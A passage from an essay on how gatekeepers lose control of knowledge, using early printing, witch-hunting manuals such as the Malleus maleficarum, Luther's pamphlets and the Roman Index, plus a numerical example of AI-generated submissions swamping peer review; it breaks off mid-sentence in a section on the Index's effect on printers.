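# When gatekeepers lose control of knowledge: early print, the penny press, the early web and AI

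## What gatekeepers do and how the claim of dangerous transitions can be tested

A gatekeeper is a person or institution that decides which claims reach the public or carry a mark of approval. Churches, press licensers, newspaper editors, medical boards and peer reviewers have all been gatekeepers. The psychologist Kurt Lewin brought the term into social science in 1943, and media scholars applied it to the people in a newsroom who choose what to print.

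Gatekeepers can lose control of knowledge. The printing press weakened the Catholic Church's control over religious writing in the sixteenth century. Parliament let England's press licensing law lapse in 1695, many American states repealed their medical licensing laws in the nineteenth century, and in the 1990s the web let anyone with an internet connection publish to everyone else online. AI systems now produce research papers, mathematical proofs and medical advice far faster than referees, editors and doctors can read them. A common view is that such periods are dangerous in a predictable way, because the old institution fails before anything can take over its work. Testing this view requires definitions and a standard for what counts as evidence.

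### Screening, certification and correction

Screening means rejecting work before it reaches the public, as when a newspaper editor discards most of the letters sent in for publication. Certification means marking work as reliable so that readers need not check it themselves, just as customers trust a licensed pharmacist without testing the pharmacist's knowledge of chemistry. Correction means finding, retracting or punishing errors after publication, as when a newspaper prints a notice that a crime story named the wrong man.

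A gatekeeper can perform some of these functions without the others. A newspaper's letters editor screens but certifies very little, since nobody believes a letter merely because the paper printed it. A consumer magazine that tests washing machines certifies without screening, because the machines it rates poorly stay on sale. Scientific journals combine the functions, and *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) separates some of them by comparing a journal with a repository and a validation platform. A repository only makes a paper visible. A validation platform also runs automated checks against a technical standard. At a journal, experts also judge whether the paper matters and are accountable for that judgment.

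People have long disputed whether one gatekeeping function can replace another. In a paper on blogging, excerpted on the blog Man Without Qualities (2008), the philosopher Alvin Goldman discusses the judge Richard Posner's argument that bloggers corrected errors better than newspapers did. Posner reasoned that millions of readers pool what they know, much as a market pools information through prices, and spread a correction almost at once, while a newspaper might need weeks to print a retraction. On this view, fast correction makes up for the lack of screening. Goldman replied that the bloggers relied on reporting that newspapers had paid for, as Posner had conceded, so the newspapers deserved part of the credit for the corrections. This dependence makes it harder to judge when a new institution is ready to replace an old one, because the new one can look self-sufficient while it still relies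 on the old. Correction also comes only after somebody has read the error, so a wrong drug dose may cause harm even if it is corrected within an hour.

### Three ways of losing control

An institution can lose control while working as before, because authors or readers go around it. Newspaper editors may be as careful as ever, but chatbots now assemble answers from their articles without sending readers to the page. Google search traffic to publishers fell by a third worldwide in the year to November 2025, according to the Reuters Institute's *The information ecosystem is being redrawn by AI*.

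Too much material, or too much bad material, can also overwhelm a gatekeeper, even when everything still passes through it. Bichler and Gopal cite a rise of about 42% in submissions to the journal *Organization Science* after the release of ChatGPT as a sign that the shock is under way.

The public may also stop believing the gatekeeper. Even if a health ministry checks every statement it issues and gets every one right, the statements will have no effect on people who assume it lies.

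When a gatekeeper is bypassed, its approval means the same as before but covers less of what people read. Swamping makes the approval itself less reliable, sometimes with no visible change in procedure. Both can lead to disbelief. For example, readers who keep finding bad papers in a good journal will eventually stop trusting it.

Swamping is the least intuitive of these, so a numerical example helps. Suppose a peer reviewer, a specialist who assesses manuscripts before a journal accepts them, passes 90% of sound papers and 20% of unsound ones. The journal normally receives 1,000 submissions a year, of which 30% are sound. Then writing a plausible paper becomes easy, and submissions triple to 3,000, of which only 10% are sound.

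| | Ordinary year | After the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Sound papers submitted | 300 | 300 |
| Unsound papers submitted | 700 | 2,700 |
| Sound papers accepted (90%) | 270 | 270 |
| Unsound papers accepted (20%) | 140 | 540 |
| Sound share of accepted papers | 66% | 33% |

The reviewer is as accurate as before, and the same 300 sound papers come in, but the chance that an accepted paper is sound has fallen from about two in three to one in three. It fell because none of the extra 2,000 papers are sound. If 30% of them had been, the sound share of accepted papers would have stayed at 66%. To restore that share, the reviewer would have to cut the pass rate for unsound papers from 20% to about 5%.

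Even that assumes the reviewer can read three times as much with the same care. Verification capacity, the amount of checking that the available experts and tools can do in a given time, seldom triples on demand. If the reviewer has time for only 1,000 of the 3,000 papers, chosen at random, 90 sound and 180 unsound papers get through. The sound share is still a third, but the journal now publishes 90 good papers a year, down from 270. Economists have begun to model what an editor should do with the papers left unread. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (Fourie, 2026), for example, includes an automated screen with fixed pass rates of the same kind, 75% and 20%.

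### The instability claim and its opposite

The best-known statement of the view that such transitions are dangerous is Clay Shirky's (2009) *Newspapers and Thinking the Unthinkable*, which explains why the American press was failing and why nobody could say what would replace it. Shirky, who taught at New York University, argued that printing presses were so expensive that most towns had room for few newspapers, and advertisers had nowhere else to advertise. Their money paid for foreign bureaus and for reporters at city council meetings, which they had never intended to fund. When the internet gave advertisers other outlets, they left, and the reporting lost its subsidy.

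Shirky drew his history from Elizabeth Eisenstein's *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). Eisenstein had noticed that historians readily described Europe before and after print but passed over the transition. Shirky's own answer was that the transition was chaotic. Printed copies of Aristotle and Galen circulated widely enough for readers to see that the two disagreed, which weakened confidence in ancient authority. He wrote that "old institutions seemed exhausted while new ones seemed untrustworthy." On this account, old arrangements break quickly, but their replacements take decades to settle.

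A successor institution is a body or practice that takes over screening, certification or correction from an older one. The transition gap is the time between the old gatekeeper's loss of control and the successor's maturity. The instability claim is that transition gaps produce predictable harms.

Shirky's essay makes a good case that the gap exists but a poor one for prediction, since he writes that "even the revolutionaries can't predict what will happen." Yet six months later, in a Harvard talk transcribed in Nieman Lab's *Clay Shirky* (2009), he made a quite specific forecast. Without reporters going to council meetings just in case, he said, towns of 500,000 people or fewer would sink into "casual, endemic, civic corruption," the kind that takes five percent off the top. The two positions are compatible, because someone who knows what a gatekeeper does can guess what will go wrong without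 it and still not know what will eventually take over its work.

Charlie Beckett, writing for the LSE (2009), accepted most of Shirky's diagnosis within a week but rejected its fatalism. He pointed out that people in 1500 experimented, made deals and fought the censors rather than waiting to see what printing would bring. Others distrust the comparison with printing altogether because, as *AI is (not) the new* (2026) argues, the break-up of the Catholic Church depended on translators and friendly princes as well as presses.

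Eleven years before Shirky, James Dewar of RAND, an American policy research institute, drew on the same book by Eisenstein but gave nearly the opposite advice. In *The Information Age and the Printing Press* (1998), Dewar argued that the press was the first true one-to-many medium and networked computers are the first true many-to-many medium, so changes of similar depth are likely. He expected unintended consequences to dominate those changes. Erasmus wanted a cleaner text of the Bible and helped open the way to the Reformation. Copernicus set out to correct an ancient astronomical treatise and help with calendar reform, and ended up overturning the medieval picture of the cosmos. Because nobody can foresee such results, Dewar concluded, governments should regulate the internet as little as possible, experiment widely and watch what happens.

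Dewar's evidence is a comparison of countries. Islamic empires suppressed printing until the nineteenth century and fell behind Europe. Within Europe, Catholic censorship of Copernicus and others hurt printers, while Dutch Protestant printers kept the new science in circulation. The comparison is loose, because the Dutch Republic differed from its Catholic neighbors in much besides its press laws. Dewar acknowledged this, calling the paper "speculation of the highest order" and the product of four weeks' work. A larger problem, which Dewar also acknowledged, is that the paper doesn't examine the disadvantages of print. Eisenstein mentioned the propaganda wars and other abuses of early print only briefly, and Dewar left them for someone else to study. The paper is therefore weak support for concluding that the advantages of print outweighed the disadvantages.

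Shirky and Dewar hardly disagree about the facts of the sixteenth century, but they differ over which period matters. Dewar compares countries over centuries, and those that left printers alone did well. Shirky is concerned with the people who live through the transition. Both can be right, because a transition may be worth having and still do serious damage that somebody could have reduced. So long-run success does not refute the instability claim, and harm during the transition does not show that the old gatekeeper should have kept its power. Dewar's argument does challenge the claim that such harms are predictable. If unintended consequences dominate, the harms were as hard to foresee as the benefits and seem predictable only in hindsight.

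### Four tests of a predictable harm

Four tests can separate a predictable harm of a transition from a misfortune that happened to fall at the same time.

1. Timing: harm rose after the gatekeeper lost control, and rose most where the loss was greatest.
2. Fit: the harm is of the kind that the missing function used to stop.
3. Recovery: the harm fell as a successor institution matured.
4. Foresight: someone could have named the harm in advance, from what people knew at the time.

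Timing and fit resemble the considerations that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed for deciding questions such as whether smoking causes cancer. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* notes that Hill did not mean them as "hard and fast rules of evidence," and the same caution applies here. Timing alone is weak evidence, because many things rise together in a period of upheaval. Adding recovery makes for much stronger evidence, because a coincidence would have to happen twice, when the harm rose and again when it fell. Foresight is a separate question, since a harm can pass all the other tests and still have surprised people at the time.

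The forecast about local corruption has been checked, so it shows how the tests work in practice. *No News is Bad News* (Matherly and Greenwood, 2023) studies the closure of 65 major American daily newspapers between 1996 and 2018. It compares federal corruption charges in court districts that lost a paper with charges in districts that did not, before and after each closure. Charges rose by 6.8% and the number of cases by 7.3%. None of the 33 estimates for the years before a closure differed significantly from zero, which counts against the possibility that papers were closing in places already growing more corrupt. After a closure, the effect started small and grew. In Brazil, where 65 dailies closed between 2011 and 2021, the pattern was similar but statistically weaker. These results are good evidence on timing. There is less evidence that harm was greatest where the loss was greatest.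 Sixteen districts lost more than one paper, and accounting for the number of closures did not change the findings.

The evidence on fit is mixed. Investigative reporters look for corruption, and drug charges, which a newspaper can do little to prevent, did not change. But Matherly and Greenwood could not find the mechanism. In *When Local Newspapers Die, Corruption Festers* (2025), a summary for the *Columbia Journalism Review*, Greenwood reports that neither the number of freedom-of-information requests nor the number of articles naming officials had any meaningful connection with corruption cases. The timing is also a problem. Charges were already up two years after a closure, but in a small sample of cases, an average of about nine years passed between the first illegal act and the charge. Officials who became corrupt because the paper had closed would mostly take longer than two years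 to be charged, although officials who were already corrupt may have grown careless.

It is still unclear whether corruption falls again once strong successors to newspapers develop. Matherly and Greenwood looked at nonprofit newsrooms, online-only sites and neighborhood news services such as Patch, and found that none of them made a measurable difference. The instability claim predicts this result while successors are immature, but so does the rival theory that something other than newspapers drives the corruption. Only evidence from a place where a strong successor has developed could decide between them.

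The case does best on foresight. In May 2009, some months before Shirky's talk, the former crime reporter David Simon told a Senate hearing that the next ten or fifteen years would be "a halcyon era for state and local political corruption." Both forecasts named a particular harm, where it would appear and why. However, the study's data begin in 1996, so both forecasts came after the period it covers had begun.

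### Why a dramatic story is not enough

Most evidence about older transitions consists of stories rather than comparisons like the one between court districts, and the stories that survive are the striking ones. The best-known twentieth-century story of harm from a new medium is that Orson Welles's radio play of *The War of the Worlds* sent Americans fleeing into the streets in fear of Martians on October 30, 1938. *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic* (BBC, 2011), by W. Joseph Campbell, a professor at American University, rebuts that story. A Princeton psychologist estimated at the time that six million people had listened and that perhaps 1.2 million of them were "frightened" or "disturbed," which is well short of panic. Newspapers reported no deaths or serious injuries. Wire services had turned scattered anecdotes into reports of national terror. Newspapers, which were losing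 advertising to radio, eagerly printed these reports and followed them with editorials on radio's responsibilities.

The story would fail the tests even if the panic had been real. It covers a single night, with no baseline for comparing the timing. No gatekeeper had lost control either, because CBS, a national network, controlled its own schedule and chose to air the play. The story also came from an older medium that stood to gain from a rival's disgrace. The same problem affects evidence from earlier centuries, since much of the surviving testimony about the evils of uncontrolled publishing comes from the people who used to control it.

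The foresight test is the easiest to pass by accident, because somebody always objects to a new medium. Critics in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries held that novels wasted young minds. In the early twentieth century they blamed radio for drawing children away from reading, and in this century they have blamed social media, as *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* recounts. With so many warnings, someone will have predicted any harm that occurs. A warning therefore counts only if it was specific enough that it could have been proved wrong. Simon's warning meets this standard because it would have been wrong if corruption charges had stayed flat in the districts that lost their papers.

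## Witch-hunting manuals in early print, 1471–1650

Niccolò Perotti, an archbishop and the author of an early Latin grammar, thought the press a great gift to mankind until he read a new edition of Pliny the Elder's *Natural History*, a Roman encyclopedia. Giovanni Andrea Bussi had edited it in haste for a Roman printing firm in 1470, less than twenty years after Gutenberg's Bible, and it was full of mistakes. Perotti warned that men of slight learning could now publish hundreds of copies of whatever they liked, with nobody responsible for checking them, according to the scholar Martin Davies's account in History of Information's *Niccolò Perotti Makes the First Call for Press Censorship*.

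In his letter, which is usually dated 1471 but may be a year older, Perotti proposed a two-part remedy (Wood, 2011, *New technology and the call for censorship*). Editors would follow a common standard and, because some would ignore it, the pope would appoint someone learned to "examine and emend" each text before printing. Perotti had himself in mind for the role. Monfasani (1988), in *The First Call for Press Censorship*, finds no earlier demand of this kind and notes that Perotti's did not concern religion, morals or politics.

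Nothing came of the plan. Bussi left, Perotti took over the job, and his own edition of Pliny appeared in 1473. A rival scholar, Domizio Calderini, accused him of corrupting 275 passages and pointed to the four hundred copies as proof. Perotti had been right that the press multiplied an editor's errors, but the proposed corrector would have made errors too. Venice later tried something similar. According to Primary Sources on Copyright, it put Andrea Navagero in charge of revising books in 1515, mainly to ensure that editions were correct.

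Perotti warned that ignorant editors would print corrupt Latin, but his warning did not cover the worst use of the early press, which was to print manuals for witch-hunters. A professor of theology wrote the most notorious of these, and a corrector looking for bad Latin would have had little reason to stop him.

### Kramer's book and its endorsements

Europeans had believed in harmful magic for centuries, but for most of the Middle Ages the authorities seldom prosecuted it. In the 1430s a few writers began to describe witches as conspirators who made a pact with the Devil, flew to assemblies where he presided, and killed babies. Historians call this the elaborated theory of witchcraft. Under this theory, an accusation that began in a village quarrel was seen as evidence of a threat to Christendom, and every suspect was assumed to have accomplices to name. The historian Brian Levack estimates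 that European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft between 1450 and 1750 and executed about 45,000 of them.

Heinrich Kramer, known in Latin as Institoris, was a Dominican friar and an inquisitor, a judge appointed by the pope to find and punish heretics. Local clergy and laymen obstructed his work, arguing that his commission did not name their dioceses or the offenses he wanted to punish. In December 1484 Pope Innocent VIII overrode them with a bull, an official papal letter, that allowed Kramer and a colleague, Jacob Sprenger, to proceed as if the commission had named every place and crime. Fordham's *Witchcraft Documents (15th Century)* prints the bull in English.

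Even with the bull, Kramer failed to convict the group of women he charged in Innsbruck in 1485. Georg Golser, the bishop of Brixen, took over the case. According to Discover Innsbruck's *The Innsbruck witch trial of 1485*, Golser's envoy found serious flaws in the procedure, a lawyer defended the accused, and all of them went free. Golser wrote that Kramer had assumed many things that nobody had proved, and in February 1486 told him to leave the diocese. A bishop could order an inquisitor out of his diocese, but he had no such power over a book printed in Speyer, in western Germany.

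That press began shipping the *Malleus maleficarum* ("Hammer of Witches") by February 1487, and probably two months earlier. Its translator, Christopher Mackay, doubts in *The Hammer of Witches* that anybody could have put together so long a work in a few months. He suspects that much of it already existed and that the Innsbruck stories were added during a final revision. If so, the book did not begin as Kramer's revenge for Innsbruck. The first part supplies arguments against priests who were preaching that witchcraft was not real. The third part explains how to run a trial. Kramer took most of it from a fourteenth-century handbook for inquisitors and addressed it to secular judges as well. He discusses whether a judge may promise a prisoner her life in return for a confession that will condemn her. One opinion he reports is that the judge may, so long as he leaves the sentencing to another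 judge.

The *Malleus* carried two endorsements at the front from the second edition on. One was the papal bull of 1484, which could not have approved the book because it was older. Papal clerks normally copied the background to a bull from the petition that requested it, so the description of witches that readers took as the pope's confirmation of Kramer's opinions was in Kramer's own words.

The other endorsement came on May 19, 1487, when the book was already on sale. Theologians at the University of Cologne had read it and approved it with varying enthusiasm. According to the official record, which Mackay (2015) translates in *Approbation and Signatures of the Doctors of the Illustrious University of Cologne*, Kramer told them that the bull permitted proceedings against witches "until their final extermination." The bull itself refers to correcting, imprisoning, punishing and chastising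 them.

Historians have argued about the Cologne document for more than a century. Joseph Hansen held that the proceedings were defective, and others have called the endorsement a forgery. A much later source reports that two of the theologians denied taking part. Mackay finds the case for forgery weak, because a forger would be unlikely to include irregularities and the head of the faculty had no reason to join a dangerous fraud.

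Whether the endorsement was genuine affects what kind of failure this was. If it was false, the book carried a mark of approval that distant readers could not check. If it was genuine, experts examined the book and approved it. Cologne also had unusually strong controls on printing. Monfasani notes that in 1479 the pope had authorized its university to police almost every aspect of the trade. The *Malleus* was printed elsewhere, but a genuine endorsement suggests that the university would have allowed it. Better screening would then have required people who rejected the elaborated theory, as well as people with the power to stop a book.

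### Testing whether the book spread the trials

The first handbook for witch-hunters came out about a generation after the first printed books, and large-scale persecution followed. *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe* (Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao, 2024) examines whether printing contributed. It covers 553 towns and cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire, the patchwork of states that covered most of Central Europe. About a quarter of them held at least one witch trial. The statistical analysis runs from 1400 to 1650 and follows each city until its first trial, with one observation per city per year and 125,163 in total.

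The three sociologists measured printing by counting the editions of the *Malleus* published in the previous ten years. Printers in nine cities produced 28 editions, about half of them by 1520 and the rest between 1574 and 1620. Most books of the time had only one edition. The sociologists were testing the theory that city leaders learned from the book that witches were an organized threat and how to try them. In this theory, many leaders waited until they saw a neighboring city hold a trial, because trials were expensive and risky.

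The study uses logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of an event while the others stay fixed. The table converts the main coefficients into multipliers, so 2 means the odds double and 0.5 means they halve. The rows for the two kinds of city government compare cities with that status to cities without it. Every other row shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise, standard deviation being a measure of how widely values typically vary. According to the model, each range has an 89% chance of containing the true value.

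| Factor | Odds of a first trial multiplied by | 89% range |
|---|---|---|
| Recent editions of the *Malleus* | 1.30 | 1.03–1.73 |
| Recent editions, weighted by nearness | 0.88 | 0.63–1.07 |
| People recently tried, weighted by nearness | 3.4 | 2.5–4.7 |
| Recent battles between Catholics and Protestants | 3.6 | 2.1–6.3 |
| Recent battles, weighted by nearness | 0.20 | 0.08–0.45 |
| Unusual temperature in the last growing season | 0.91 | 0.79–1.05 |
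| Unusual rainfall in the last growing season | 0.98 | 0.84–1.14 |
| Free or imperial city | 4.8 | 1.8–12.8 |
| Member of the Hanseatic League | 0.12 | 0.04–0.32 |

When the number of recent editions rose from its average of 1.09 to 2.82, the odds of a first trial rose by 29.7%. The uncertainty range includes both a very small effect and a rise of more than 70%. Doten-Snitker and colleagues call the association modest, and it is even smaller in absolute terms, because a city had only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of holding its first trial in any given year. Among a hundred cities over ten years, the extra editions would mean roughly 1.3 first trials instead of one.

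Distance from the printing city made no clear difference. A comparable rise in the number of people recently tried nearby more than tripled the odds. Cities with trade ties to other well-connected cities had roughly twelve times the odds, although that estimate is very imprecise.

The lack of a distance effect is a serious weakness. If being near a press had brought trials sooner, the edition count weighted by nearness should have shown an effect. The plain count of recent editions was the same for all 553 cities in any one year. The 29.7% therefore comes from comparing years that followed a burst of printing with years that did not, and anything else that changed across the empire in those years could have produced it. Such a count can mislead, as it does for battles. Years with many recent battles had more first trials, yet cities close to the fighting had fewer.

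Doten-Snitker and colleagues reply that books travel, and that distance does not weaken their contents as it weakens a neighbor's example. They also point out that the surviving records list editions but not the number of copies or where people bought them. They expect that better records would show a stronger association. This is a reasonable explanation for not finding an effect of distance, but the case for printing then rests on the comparison between years.

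Printers may also have been meeting existing demand from people who wanted to hunt witches, in which case the editions would be a symptom of the persecution. Doten-Snitker and colleagues reply that local demand would have produced more trials, since only five of the nine printing cities held any, and three of those five held none after 1489. But if books traveled as easily as the argument about distance requires, a printer in a city without trials could have sold to zealous readers elsewhere, so the reply rules out little more than demand in the printer's own town.

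The study also leaves out villages and small towns, and because it stops at a city's first trial, it cannot explain why some persecutions grew so large. It also cannot show who read the *Malleus*. For that, Doten-Snitker and colleagues turn to individual cases. Nuremberg's council consulted the book in 1489 when weighing charges against residents, and in the early 1580s the authorities in Trier explicitly used it to justify trials. They also describe a case that did not depend on a printed manual. In 1484 a chaplain in Ravensburg invited Kramer to investigate a group of women, and two of them were executed. The chaplain then moved to a better post in nearby Isny and promoted a hunt that killed dozens.

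### Rival explanations and the end of the trials

Three quarters of the cities never held a trial, so access to the *Malleus* cannot have been enough to cause one. The economists Peter Leeson and Jacob Russ, who compiled the trial data that the 2024 study uses, argue that Catholic and Protestant churches were competing for followers. Prosecuting witches advertised a church's power to protect people from the Devil, and this was most useful where the two faiths were competing for the same people. Their theory explains the dates better than the first printing does, because the most intense persecutions came in the late sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, long after 1487 but during the religious conflict. However, the second run of *Malleus* editions began in 1574, so religious rivalry and printing could have worked together. The battle figures give the theory only partial support, since fighting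 close to a city was associated with fewer first trials.

Another pair of economists, Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama, blame witch trials on weak central government. Convicting a witch usually meant breaking the ordinary rules of evidence, and local judges could do so when no higher court supervised them. In France, they found that trials became rarer in regions where the crown got better at collecting taxes. They treat this as a sign that the central state could also make its judges follow the rules, though tax revenue is an indirect measure of how well judges behaved. The results from Central Europe are mixed. Free and imperial cities, which governed themselves or answered only to the emperor, had nearly five times the odds of a first trial, as the theory predicts. Cities in the Hanseatic League, an alliance of trading towns, were also largely independent but had much lower odds. Most of them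 lay in the north and east, far from the presses that printed the *Malleus* and from the later religious battlefronts, so their location may explain the difference.

How the trials ended favors Johnson and Koyama. In 1624 the Parlement of Paris, the high court for much of northern France, ordered that lower courts' witchcraft sentences be appealed to it automatically, and it upheld only a minority of the death sentences. In Spain, after the Inquisition held a large trial of Basque suspects in 1610, one of its judges, Alonso de Salazar Frías, questioned many of the people who had confessed and found no proof that any witchcraft had taken place. In 1614 the Inquisition adopted strict rules of evidence, which all but ended executions for witchcraft by its own tribunals. The German lands had no court with comparable control over local judges, and some of the worst persecutions took place there,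 at Würzburg from 1625 to 1631 and at Bamberg from 1627 to 1632.

These courts dealt with judges' conduct and left the manuals in circulation. Critics had also been using print. In 1489, within three years of the *Malleus*, the lawyer Ulrich Molitor published a dialogue on witches. Molitor accepted that witchcraft existed but dismissed the gatherings with the Devil as dreams, and warned courts against relying on confessions made under torture because they were often false. Printers reissued both books through the 1490s. The correction came quickly, yet the worst trials took place more than a century later, which counts against Richard Posner's argument that quick correction can make up for missing screening.

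## Luther's pamphlets and the Roman Index of forbidden books

The German printing trade that supplied witch-hunters with manuals also spread the writings of Martin Luther, a friar who taught theology at Wittenberg in Saxony. In October 1517 Luther circulated ninety-five theses, or propositions for debate, against the sale of indulgences, which the Church said would reduce the punishment for sins. Within months printers in several German cities had published them. By 1520 Luther had written 30 works that sold more than 300,000 copies, according to Rubin's 2012 draft of *Printing and Protestants*.

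In 1501 the pope told German bishops and inquisitors to stop the printing of forbidden books. In 1520 a papal bull condemned Luther's errors, and in 1521 Emperor Charles V banned reading or owning Luther's works. But enforcement in the Holy Roman Empire depended on many princes and city councils, and some of them sided with Luther.

The pamphlets were also hard to stop. A typical one was about eight pages long, so it was cheap and easy to hide. Authors wrote them to be read aloud to people who could not read. Books were expensive to transport and there was no copyright, so printers usually copied a pamphlet from another city instead of importing it. Seizing one printer's stock did little, because others could set the same text in a few days. Preachers also carried the arguments to people who never bought a pamphlet. Pettegree's *Print and the Reformation* adds that Luther worked with the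 artist Lucas Cranach on the pamphlets' design. In places hostile to the Reformation, a recognizable design put anyone who sold or owned a pamphlet at risk.

Many printers cared more about sales than doctrine. Johann Schott had a success with Luther's *Babylonian Captivity* in 1520 and a few weeks later published the papal bull condemning Luther. All five major firms in Strasbourg, including one run by a committed Catholic, printed Protestant works. Both examples come from *New Media and Market Structure* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2017), a preliminary draft on how competition among printers affected what they published.

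### Printing presses and Protestant cities

Historians have long disagreed about how much print contributed to the Reformation. The final version of *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2014) reports that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600.

In the 2012 draft's raw data, cities with presses were less likely to become Protestant. Presses tended to go to large cities and to the seats of bishops, and bishops' cities resisted the Reformation. Rubin therefore controlled for each city's size, its distance from Wittenberg, the presence of a bishop or university, and several other traits. With these controls, cities with presses were more likely to have become Protestant by 1560 and 1600, but there was no clear difference by 1530, when the pamphlet campaign should have mattered most.

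Rubin suspected that something unmeasured, such as literacy before printing, still hid part of the effect, so he used each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg had worked. Most early printers were Gutenberg's assistants and partners, who carried a semi-secret craft outward from there. Cities closer to Mainz were more likely to have a press but, Rubin argues, had no other reason related to that closeness to turn Protestant. Differences in printing that come only from distance should therefore show the effect of the press itself.

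| Protestant by | Effect of a press, comparing similar cities | Effect of a press, using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | No clear effect | 52.1 points |
| 1560 | 9.4 points | 43.6 points |
| 1600 | 11.0 points | 28.7 points |

The estimates in the last column are up to nearly five times as large as those beside them, so the results depend heavily on the assumption about Mainz. Rubin checked that distance from Mainz did not predict whether a city had a bishop, governed itself or had grown quickly in the fifteenth century, but no check can rule out every other link between geography and religion. His main technique is also designed for a cause that varies by degrees, whereas a city either had a press or did not. When he used a technique designed for yes-or-no causes, the results were weaker, and the estimate for 1600 turned negative, though statistically indistinguishable from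 zero. The evidence that early presses helped the Reformation spread at first is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate for 1600.

Dittmar and Seabold asked whether the number of printers in a city mattered. About 40% of printing cities had only one firm. A sole printer who relied on the city council for work had good reason not to offend it, and most councils opposed the reformers at first. Where several firms competed, printing Protestant works gave a firm a way to win customers from its rivals.

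Dittmar and Seabold used the deaths of printers to test whether competition among printers led to more Protestant printing. Simply comparing cities would prove little, because a lively city might have attracted both printers and Protestants. A master printer's death weakened his firm and often broke up agreements that had kept rivals out. In Venice, for example, the two largest printers formed a syndicate in 1480, but both died within a year and the syndicate collapsed. The timing of a death had little to do with what the townspeople would later think of Luther. If cities where a printer died shortly before 1517 gained competitors and then printed more Protestant works, competition is the likely reason.

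They found this pattern after sorting thousands of religious works by unknown authors into Protestant and Catholic. They trained a statistical program on the titles of 459 authors whose religion was known, and it classified 86% of them correctly. Cities with more competition before 1517 printed more religious works afterward, especially Protestant ones. Cities that printed more Protestant works from 1518 to 1521 were also more likely to pass a Reformation law by 1554. These laws reformed worship and set up public schools. A typical difference in Protestant output was associated with a chance of such a law that was six to nine percentage points higher. This figure is only a correlation, but the estimates based on printers' deaths point the same way.

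### Merchants' manuals and city growth

The freedom that let printers sell Luther's pamphlets also let them sell books that nobody had ordered them to suppress, such as merchants' manuals. Printers across Europe issued 1,151 editions of these manuals between 1474 and 1600. The manuals taught arithmetic with Arabic numerals, double-entry bookkeeping and the use of bills of exchange, which let merchants settle debts in distant cities without moving coins. Italian merchants had known most of these methods since the 1300s, but the methods spread slowly before printing.

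Dittmar and Seabold compared 239 cities and found that those that printed more manuals grew faster between 1500 and 1600. Printing ten more manuals over the century was associated with a population about 8% larger in 1600. The total number of books printed made no difference once they accounted for manuals, which suggests that the content of the books mattered more than the volume of printing.

Growing cities have more merchants, and merchants buy manuals, so the growth may have come before the manuals. To test this, Dittmar and Seabold again used printers' deaths. The deaths of printers who specialized in manuals brought new firms into that trade and predicted faster growth, while the deaths of other printers did not. People in their late teens at the time were also more likely to become notable in business and the professions, but not in the Church or the nobility. These contrasts make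 it less likely that the deaths only reflect the size of a city's printing industry. The deaths could still reflect earlier growth, because a city whose trade was already growing may have had more printers of manuals, and therefore more deaths among them.

### Print and the religious violence

The Reformation's opponents could point to severe harm within a decade. In 1524 peasants across much of Germany rose against their lords, and as many as 100,000 people died in the revolt. Print helped the rebels. The Twelve Articles, a list of their demands supported by Bible passages, went through about two dozen editions in a few months of 1525. In one pamphlet Luther urged both sides to make peace, and in a later one he told the princes to kill the rebels. Wars between Catholics and Protestants followed in Germany, France and the Netherlands.

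Most historians think print helped spread these conflicts but was not their main cause. The peasants' complaints about rents and serfdom were older than Luther. In France, noble families were fighting over control of a weak crown, and the Dutch revolt was also a revolt against Spanish rule. Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, whose history of the book otherwise makes large claims for printing, called it "ridiculous" to treat the Reformation as a product of the press. Eisenstein thought print was much more important. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, accept that print was crucial in Germany in Luther's first years but question whether assumptions based on Germany apply elsewhere.

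Print may have had more effect on how far a religious conflict spread than on whether it became violent. After the Church burned the Czech reformer Jan Hus in 1415, decades before Gutenberg's press, Bohemia went through some fifteen years of religious war. Hus's movement did not spread across Europe as Luther's did, and some historians attribute this partly to the lack of a press.

Suppressing print did not reliably bring peace either. The Habsburg rulers of the Low Countries began posting lists of forbidden works in 1521 and burned nearly 2,000 Protestants between 1523 and 1555, yet a long war broke out there in the 1560s. Italy and Spain had no such civil wars, but their inquisitions had crushed small Protestant groups before they could grow, so book censorship alone cannot explain the difference.

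### How the Index worked

The first formal catalogs of banned books came from the University of Paris in 1544, the University of Louvain in 1546 and the city of Venice in 1549. Pope Paul IV published the first Roman Index in 1559. It condemned about 1,000 writings, more than half of which contained nothing against religion and were banned because their authors had left the Catholic faith. Printers and booksellers protested, and a papal commission replaced the list in 1564 with one that also set out general rules for censors.

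One section of the 1564 Index listed heretics whose works were all forbidden, including any they had yet to write. Another listed particular books by authors who were still Catholic, and a third covered anonymous works. From 1571 a committee of cardinals, the Congregation of the Index, updated the list. Several works by one of its own members, the Padua professor Jacques-Hyacinthe Serry, ended up on the Index.

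Governments and local inquisitors enforced the Index. Officials in Venice inspected books at the customs house, in shops and in warehouses. They burned forbidden books and fined the booksellers who had them. Readers risked excommunication and the loss of their property. Authors' fates varied widely. The Inquisition had Giordano Bruno burned in 1600, but the poet John Barclay, whose satire of a Jesuit school went on the Index in 1608, later moved to Rome at the pope's invitation and lived there until his death.

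The censors suspended some books only "until corrected," meaning they could circulate again once certain passages were removed or rewritten. A corrected edition of Boccaccio's *Decameron*, printed in Florence in 1573, kept many of the sexual adventures but turned sinful monks and nuns into lay people. In 1616 the Congregation suspended Copernicus's book on the motion of the Earth, and in 1620 it published a short list of changes to present the theory as only a hypothesis. Owners could make the changes in ink. Most surviving copies from Italy have them, but few from other Catholic countries do.

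The Index was therefore a system for screening and correcting books, and approval could be valuable to printers. Christophe Plantin of Antwerp, who had permission to print official Catholic texts, published more than forty editions of one prayer book, according to the University of Oregon's *Catholic Reformation*.

### How much control the Church regained

Rome claimed that the Index bound all Catholics, but its reach was mostly limited to Italy. France and most of Germany rejected it, while Spain kept its own list. *Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021) measured the effect of each list on printers within 500 kilometers of the city that issued it. The study compared banned authors with other authors in the three decades before and after the list came out. The middle column of the table gives the chance that printers in a given city published a given banned author in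 a given decade.

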